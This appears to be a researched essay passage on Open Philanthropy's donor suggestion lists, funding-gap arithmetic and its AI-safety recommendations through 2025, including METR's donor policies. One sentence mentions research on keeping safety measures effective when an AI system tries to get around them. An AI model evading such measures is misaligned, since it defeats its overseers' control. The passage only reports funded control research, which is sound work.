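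In March 2017, in a passage that MIRI quoted, Open Philanthropy wrote that it typically avoided providing more than 50% of a group's funding because the group's finances would then be "fragile", but later that year it reported supplying about three-quarters of the Center for Health Security's budget. Most of the rest came from the US government. Jaime Yassif, who wrote the entry, estimated that the center could absorb another $500,000 a year.

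Other program officers described the limit without giving a number. Bollard and his colleague Amanda Hungerford wrote in 2018 that Open Phil had just granted the Humane League $10 million over three and a half years, but had not filled the group's whole funding gap because Open Phil did not like to be too significant a part of a group's budget. In 2019 Berger did not want Open Phil to be the dominant funder of California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. He was also wary of letting the International Refugee Assistance Project depend on Open Phil, because he was unsure how much Open Phil would spend on immigration policy in the long run. His uncertainty gives donors a more specific reason to help the project, since it might one day have to manage without Open Phil.

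### What an outside dollar adds

How much a donation adds to a group's income depends on how Open Phil responds to it. Suppose a research group could use $2 million well next year and other donors have promised $600,000. A reader then gives another $1,000. Open Phil might give a fixed $500,000 whatever others do, match other donors until it supplies half of the full budget, or fill the remaining gap.

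| Open Phil's approach | Its grant before and after the gift | The group's income before and after | Added by the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $500,000, then $500,000 | $1,100,000, then $1,101,000 | $1,000 |
| Matching up to half | $600,000, then $601,000 | $1,200,000, then $1,202,000 | $2,000 |
| Filling the gap | $1,400,000, then $1,399,000 | $2,000,000, then $2,000,000 | $0 |

A $1,000 gift from an outside donor can therefore raise the group's budget by $1,000, by $2,000 or not at all. In each case, total giving to charity rises by $1,000, provided that Open Phil eventually spends all its money. If Open Phil matches the gift, the extra $1,000 comes out of its other grants or its savings. If it would otherwise have filled the gap itself, it has $1,000 more to spend elsewhere. Matching is therefore good news for donors who think the group is better than whatever else Open Phil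 would fund, and bad news for those who think it is worse.

A grant to 80,000 Hours shows how hard it could be to know which case applied. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to make another grant at the start of 2018, equal to the smallest of three amounts:

- $1.25 million;
- whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017;
- whatever it needed to have $3.75 million in the bank.

Each amount corresponds to one row of the table. If $1.25 million was the smallest, the grant was fixed, and each dollar from other donors raised the total by one dollar. If the sum from other donors was the smallest, Open Phil matched each dollar they gave. If the amount based on the bank balance was the smallest, each dollar that donors added to the balance reduced the grant by a dollar.

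Open Philanthropy roughly estimated a grant of $750,000 to $1.25 million. The sum from other donors turned out to be the smallest, and it recommended $510,000. A reader who gave $1,000 to 80,000 Hours in 2017 thus added about $2,000 to its income, but could not have been sure of this at the time. Few other grants came with a published formula.

Carl Shulman's *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) examined splitting, in which a large donor commits to a set percentage of a funding gap each year. Outside donations can displace some of the large donor's giving if unfilled gaps carry over, even though splitting seems to guarantee that an outside dollar adds a full dollar because the large donor does not reduce that year's grant in response ("funging").

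Suppose a group needs $1 million for a one-off project and Open Phil pays half of the remaining amount each year. After the first grant, $500,000 remains. If nobody else gives, Open Phil pays $250,000 the next year. If a reader gives $1,000 first, $499,000 remains and Open Phil pays $249,500. So $500 of the reader's gift has replaced Open Phil's money, and more of it will in later years. The example fits yearly salaries less well, because a group that cannot afford a researcher this year permanently loses that year's work.

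### MIRI's grants and the claim of shrinking room

MIRI's grants partly test Muehlhauser's claim that the best opportunities had less room for more funding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* reports that the committee's votes led to a two-year grant in February 2019, on top of the three-year grant from 2017. An addition in November brought the 2019 grant to $2,652,500. The next grant, of $7,703,750 over two years, was MIRI's largest to date. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021.

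The table below compares Open Phil's support with MIRI's budget. The 2019 row assumes that both grants were paid out evenly, and the last budget is calculated from MIRI's figure of 60%.

| Grant | Open Phil's support per year | MIRI's yearly budget | Left for other donors and reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.5 million | About $2 million | About $1.5 million |
| 2017 | $1.25 million | About $2.5 million | About $1.25 million |
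| 2019, with the 2017 grant | About $2.6 million | About $6 million | About $3.4 million |
| 2020, with the rest of the 2019 grant | $4.38 million | About $7.3 million | About $2.9 million |

Open Phil's support for MIRI grew almost ninefold in four years, but MIRI's spending grew too. On these figures, MIRI needed about twice as much from other donors in 2020 as in 2016, even though Open Phil was paying for a larger share of its spending.

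The remaining funding gap was smaller than the last column suggests, because MIRI had savings and other large donors. In December 2019 it asked the public for $1 million towards a 2020 budget of about $6.8 million. That would give it the 15 to 18 months of reserves it wanted. The smaller gap fits better with Muehlhauser's claim, although he may have had another group in mind, such as 80,000 Hours, whose support soon rose much further. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2019)* records $4,795,803 over two years, nearly five times the yearly rate of the 2018 grant.

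The timing was awkward for donors who followed the committee's advice on MIRI. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* dates its $6,243,750 part of the new grant to February 2020, about two months after the list. (Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, was to supply the other $1.46 million, but Open Phil later dropped its partnership with him and other funders paid instead.) MIRI wrote that the new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow. Committee members considered room for more funding when they voted, so they might have given more if MIRI had raised less in December. They published no formula, so donors could not tell whether a gift in December had reduced the grant in February.

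Open Philanthropy also published less about its reasoning as the sums grew. It published a long review with its $500,000 grant in 2016. In a short page on the 2020 grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's combined judgments had set the amount. By then its share had passed the half it was aiming for in 2017, and it did not explain why on the page.

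### The 2020 list

Karnofsky (2020) introduced the sixth list on November 25 in *Suggestions for individual donors from Open Philanthropy Staff*. Open Philanthropy dropped the heading "Why we haven't fully funded it" from every entry because, Karnofsky explained, most of the grants came from limited budgets for each cause. Cockburn's criminal justice team had left out the heading for the same reason a year earlier, when it had many grantees to which it would have given more if it could.

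A budget limit is useful to know about because it suggests that a group is short of money for reasons other than doubts about its work. But Karnofsky wrote "in most cases", so readers could not tell which groups it applied to. The Center for Global Development, the refugee project and California YIMBY all returned from the 2019 list, but without Berger's explanations of why Open Phil was limiting its support. In 2023, readers complained about missing explanations of this kind.

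Karnofsky also changed how groups were chosen. The 2020 list contained groups that suited individual donors, rather than groups whose funding gaps Open Phil had left unfilled. They usually suited donors because they could use almost any amount of money, and sometimes because staff thought they would appeal to readers. He warned that they were not necessarily Open Phil's strongest grantees.

The list included no AI safety or longtermist group. As in earlier years, Karnofsky promised "some assorted and 'meta' suggestions last" in the introduction, but the list ended with California YIMBY. The copy on the Effective Altruism Forum has the same entries, so the promise was probably left over from an older introduction. The post no longer included the committee's six groups or Muehlhauser's advice, which Zabel had repeated in 2019. Karnofsky gave no reason. The suggestions came only from program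 staff who chose to provide them, so it may be that nobody working on AI had offered any.

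## 2021 to 2026: the lapse, the return and the new AI suggestions

Open Philanthropy published no list in 2021 or 2022. Its blog index lists no posts between one on November 19, 2021, about its support for GiveWell's charities, and one on January 3, 2022, about new program officers. A fuller index, which Open Philanthropy maintained into 2024, lists none between November 23, 2022 and January 12, 2023. The next list is dated December 19, 2023.

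Open Phil does not appear to have announced that it was stopping the suggestions or explained why. In 2023 Alexander Berger, by then its chief executive, wrote only that "in past years, we sometimes published suggestions", and a year later the staff were calling the list a tradition.

### Possible reasons for the lapse

The causes can therefore only be inferred. One possible cause is that small donors seemed to matter less in those years because there was so much more money. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger reported that Open Phil had recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021, against a forecast of over $200 million, and hoped to roughly double the amount in 2022. *EA and the current funding situation*, an essay from the same period, said effective altruism had done very well at raising potential funding for its top causes. Money was tighter when the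 list came back. According to GiveWell's *Responses to Board comments* (2023), Open Phil had recently told GiveWell to expect its support to keep falling from $350 million in 2022.

The timing only roughly fits the idea that plentiful money stopped the lists. Most of the growth in 2021 came from support for GiveWell's recommendations, which rose from $100 million to $300 million, and the lists had mainly suggested groups in other causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was another very large donor to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. If plentiful money was the cause, this sudden shortage was a good reason to revive the lists a month later, but Open Phil waited another year. Plentiful money was also a weak reason to stop advising people. Benjamin Todd's *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* argued that the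 good done by an extra dollar had probably declined but was still high, and that small donors could sometimes beat large ones.

The lists had also lost contributors. In November 2021, a few weeks before a list would have been due, Chloe Cockburn's criminal justice programme, which had supplied suggestions since 2015, left to become an independent organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in seed funding from Open Phil. Karnofsky and Berger also reported that Open Phil was winding down grants on US macroeconomic policy and no longer had full-time staff leading its work on immigration or housing. The refugee project and California YIMBY, both on the 2020 list, came from those last two fields. A shorter list would still have been possible in 2021, because the farm animal team remained, as did the Center for Global Development, a grantee that staff had suggested many times. Both reappeared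 in 2023.

Changes in leadership may also have contributed to the lapse and return. Karnofsky introduced the lists in 2015, 2019 and 2020. In June 2021 Berger became co-chief executive and took over global health and wellbeing, while Karnofsky kept the longtermist grants. Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023 and introduced a new list five months later. However, Berger had contributed to the first list and could have arranged one in 2021 or 2022.

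The change in staff explains the timing somewhat better than the money does. The list may also have lapsed without anyone deciding to end it. Someone had to ask colleagues for entries and compile them, and perhaps nobody did in those two busy years.

### The return in December 2023

Berger repeated most of the old caveats. As in 2020, many groups were included because they suited individual donors. Staff again did not separately explain why Open Phil had left a funding gap.

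A commenter on Berger's Effective Altruism Forum post asked why Open Phil was not funding these groups, or not funding them more. In theory, the commenter wrote, the marginal dollar should be worth about the same at everything Open Phil supports, at least within one cause. If an extra dollar did more good at one grantee than at another, Open Phil could move money from the second to the first until the difference disappeared. A donor who followed the list would then do no more good than one who picked another grantee in the same field.

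One reply quoted Berger's caveat about groups that suit individuals and added that donors may weigh things differently from Open Phil. Someone then asked what made the groups suitable and complained that it was "pretty hard to tell what is going on". They suspected that the reasons were often sensitive, for example that a group preferred not to take more of Open Phil's money. Nobody had answered the question by July 2026.

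The complaint is fair for some entries but not others. James Snowden suggested several groups that promote effective giving. He explained that Open Phil tried not to be any group's only funder, and he understood that they all had funding gaps as a result. He included Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, even though he thought it had enough money for the short term, because he valued a stable and varied set of funders. But he also said that a lack of funding severely constrained Probably Good, a careers service, and did not explain why Open Phil had left it short of money.

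Berger gave the most direct answer to the question about marginal dollars in the 2024 list, where he expected GiveWell's marginal opportunity to be 0–30% less cost-effective than Open Phil's own standard for global health. He thought the uncertainty was much larger than that difference. By 2025, he thought the two were about equally cost-effective. None of the AI entries included such a comparison.

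Another reader asked why anyone should give more weight to Open Phil's staff than to other people who had thought hard about giving. A staff member who had helped assemble the post replied, "I don't necessarily think you should." The staff member gave moderate weight to suggestions from people in research roles, inside or outside Open Phil, and added that enough people had called the posts valuable to make another one worthwhile. A joint post was also convenient, since colleagues were more willing to send a few sentences than to write a whole post. These reasons don't explain why the posts had stopped.

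### The AI suggestions from 2023 to 2025

AI had been missing from the 2020 list. It now had a place every year.

| List | Suggestion | Suggested by | Case for outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Julian Hazell | Open Phil wanted to become a minority contributor |
| 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Nick Gabrieli | None specific to individuals |
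| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Will Henshall | Open Phil was matching donations one for one |
| 2024 | Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nick Gabrieli | Among the grantees that would gain most from more varied funders |
| 2024 | Pooled funds | Catherine Brewer | Managers often have more time, expertise and access |
| 2025 | Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) | Peter Favaloro and the technical AI safety team | More money would help it hire; not a grantee |

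Horizon helps technical experts move into government and policy jobs. Hazell thought governments could handle AI well only with enough expertise of their own, and that Horizon had already added to Washington's knowledge of AI. By 2024 Horizon's fellows had worked in Republican and Democratic congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and Gabrieli reported near-perfect satisfaction among their hosts. Both Hazell and Gabrieli warned that the fellows also worked on many issues besides catastrophic risk.

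Hazell hoped Open Phil would become a minority contributor to Horizon, but this could happen with or without Horizon growing. Suppose Horizon had a budget of $5 million and Open Phil paid $4 million of it. Other donors could bring Open Phil's share below half by adding more than $3 million to the budget, or by replacing more than $1.5 million of Open Phil's money. Hazell saw a lot of room for growth, which makes the first more likely, but he did not commit Open Phil to keeping its grant at the same level.

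The matching offer for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was clearer. This British think tank develops policy on extreme risks, including AI and biological ones, and Henshall thought more money would let it do more research and meet more policymakers. A reader's $1,000 would bring it $2,000. Henshall gave no cap or closing date, so a donor needed to check that the match still applied.

Americans for Responsible Innovation was an advocacy group led by Brad Carson, a former congressman and Defense Department official. Gabrieli valued that it had an experienced team and refused industry money, and cited a letter the group had organised urging Congress to authorise the federal AI Safety Institute. The group is a 501(c)(4), so its donors get no tax deduction. A year earlier, a reader had complained that the 2023 list included too little national political work, including on AI.

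Brewer's entry on pooled funds repeated Dewey's 2017 advice to let someone with more time choose. She listed the Emerging Challenges Fund for donors who prefer established groups, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund for urgent opportunities, and the Long-Term Future Fund for early and exploratory work. The Long-Term Future Fund's manager had run short of time in 2018, so Brewer's general argument depends a good deal on who is running a fund in a given year.

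Open Philanthropy (2025) still used its old name in a November 6 newsletter, and the December 19 list was the first under the name Coefficient Giving. The only AI group on that list was METR, which tests how well AI systems complete complex tasks without human help (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Favaloro's team rated METR's measurements of AI capabilities among the best in the field. They also praised its work on frontier AI safety policies, in which companies set out how they will test for and respond to catastrophic risks. Nine major companies had adopted such policies, and several had publicly credited METR with helping to develop theirs.

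No list for 2026 had appeared by December 5, 2026. Two of the last three lists came out on December 19, so this is not yet a sign of another lapse.

### From research institutes to policy and evaluation

None of the research groups from the earlier AI entries reappeared in the new ones. Oxford University closed FHI in April 2024. MIRI shifted its main effort that year from technical research to policy and public communication. Ought spun off Elicit, its AI research assistant, as a separate company in 2023. CHAI continued at Berkeley with the five-year grant it had received in 2021.

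This explains FHI's absence but not the choice of policy groups. Part of the explanation is that policy groups benefit more from having varied funders. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in work such as delivering services, because a group's funders affect its standing with the people it wants to persuade. A group working on European policy, for instance, benefits from having identifiably European donors. This reason applied much less to MIRI in 2016, because a mathematical proof is equally good whoever funds it.

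There was also more policy work to support. Open Philanthropy wrote that progress in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and led to many promising new projects. The suggestions probably also depended on who volunteered. Hazell worked on AI governance, and on the day the 2023 list came out he also published a post on the kinds of people that field needed. In 2025, the only AI entry came from the technical safety team, which chose a research organisation.

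The lists are therefore a poor guide to where the grants went. Open Phil was still funding technical research, including work at Redwood Research on keeping safety measures effective when an AI system tries to get around them. It admitted that it had been slow to see how much more valuable technical safety work was becoming and was trying to catch up.

### METR's rules on donors

METR assesses the companies that build the most advanced AI, so it has reason to be careful about who funds it. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. The Audacious Project provided METR's first large institutional funding. Its other supporters include several foundations, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR explains in *Why donate?* that it relies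 on a wide range of independent donors to keep its evaluations trustworthy.

METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. When its founder, Beth Barnes, appealed for money in 2025, METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In *Quick takes*, Barnes listed these gifts and METR's free access to models as examples of conflicting incentives. By December 2026, METR could no longer accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, though it still has free access to models.

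METR's pages on funding do not mention Coefficient Giving, and Favaloro's team did not explain why METR was not a grantee. The most plausible reason is a wish to avoid conflicts of interest. In late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote in his *Quick takes* that some organisations may prefer funders without Open Phil's or Good Ventures' past or present connections to AI companies and other grantees. A commenter there recalled that the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, had avoided Open Phil's money for a time over conflicts of interest, although Open Phil had funded it in 2022. The best-known connection was that of Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. However, he had left Open Phil in April 2024, so that connection alone would not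 explain why METR was not a grantee in December 2025.

If METR does decline Coefficient's money, the objection from 2023 doesn't apply to its entry. Coefficient cannot fund METR until an extra dollar there does only as much good as one spent elsewhere, and a reader's donation cannot displace a grant that METR would refuse. METR also had a specific use for donations, which was hiring. Barnes called hiring the central constraint on METR's research, and METR had to compete for staff with companies whose pay offers she described as skyrocketing.

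One reader of Barnes's appeal still tentatively thought METR was not the best choice for individual effective altruists. The Audacious Project's support suggested that METR could raise money from people outside the movement, who would otherwise spend it less well by the reader's standards. Many grantmakers also give only or mainly to ordinary charities, so 501(c)(4) groups might be more neglected options for donors who can support them. On that reasoning, Americans for Responsible Innovation, from the previous year's list, was the better candidate.

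### What a single large funder leaves to others

Good Ventures still paid for most of the grants that Open Phil recommended, but by 2024 the two no longer wanted to fund all the same things. Jeff Kaufman (2024) wrote in *Advisors for Smaller Major Donors?* that Good Ventures seemed to have withdrawn from work on wild animals, invertebrates, digital minds (AI systems that might have morally important experiences) and gene editing. Donors who trusted Open Phil's priorities more than Good Ventures' could help replace the lost money. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures also did not see itself as the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy.

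People disagreed about how much this mattered. A critic in Muehlhauser's thread estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of all the giving that Open Phil influenced, so few groups it turned down would find money elsewhere. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, and the critic conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI governance. Muehlhauser also wrote that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre AI policy work, and that his team had found only a few projects good enough to recommend. If he was right, a small donor could add little there, even though the largest funder had stepped back.

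By October 2025 Open Phil was presenting these gaps as a reason for others to give. It claimed it could typically offer outside funders opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It cited the work that Good Ventures would not fund, the policy groups that needed varied donors, its own blind spots and the small size of the field. Climate philanthropy had received about $9–15 billion in 2023, which Open Phil estimated was 20 times the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2024, implying roughly $450–750 million for the latter.

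The multiplier contradicts the theory that marginal dollars should be worth the same. The reasons for it are sound, since Good Ventures cannot equalize their value where it will not give, or where its own money would do less good than someone else's. But Open Phil published no calculation behind the figure and was trying to attract donors. It addressed the post to people giving at least $250,000 a year, for whom it would put together a custom set of grants.

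Part of the multiplier may come from matching. Many of Open Phil's top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source, so Open Phil estimated that a dollar from another funder could allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. That is close to the maximum under such a rule. If a group limits Good Ventures to 50% of its income, each outside dollar lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures, but with a 40% limit it can accept only another 67 cents. Outside money has this effect only if Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows.

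The published AI suggestions reflect only some of these gaps. Horizon and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience fit the argument for more varied funders. None of the groups named in 2024 or 2025 worked mainly on digital minds or was identifiably conservative, so small donors who wanted to replace money that Good Ventures had withdrawn or withheld from such groups had to find them elsewhere.
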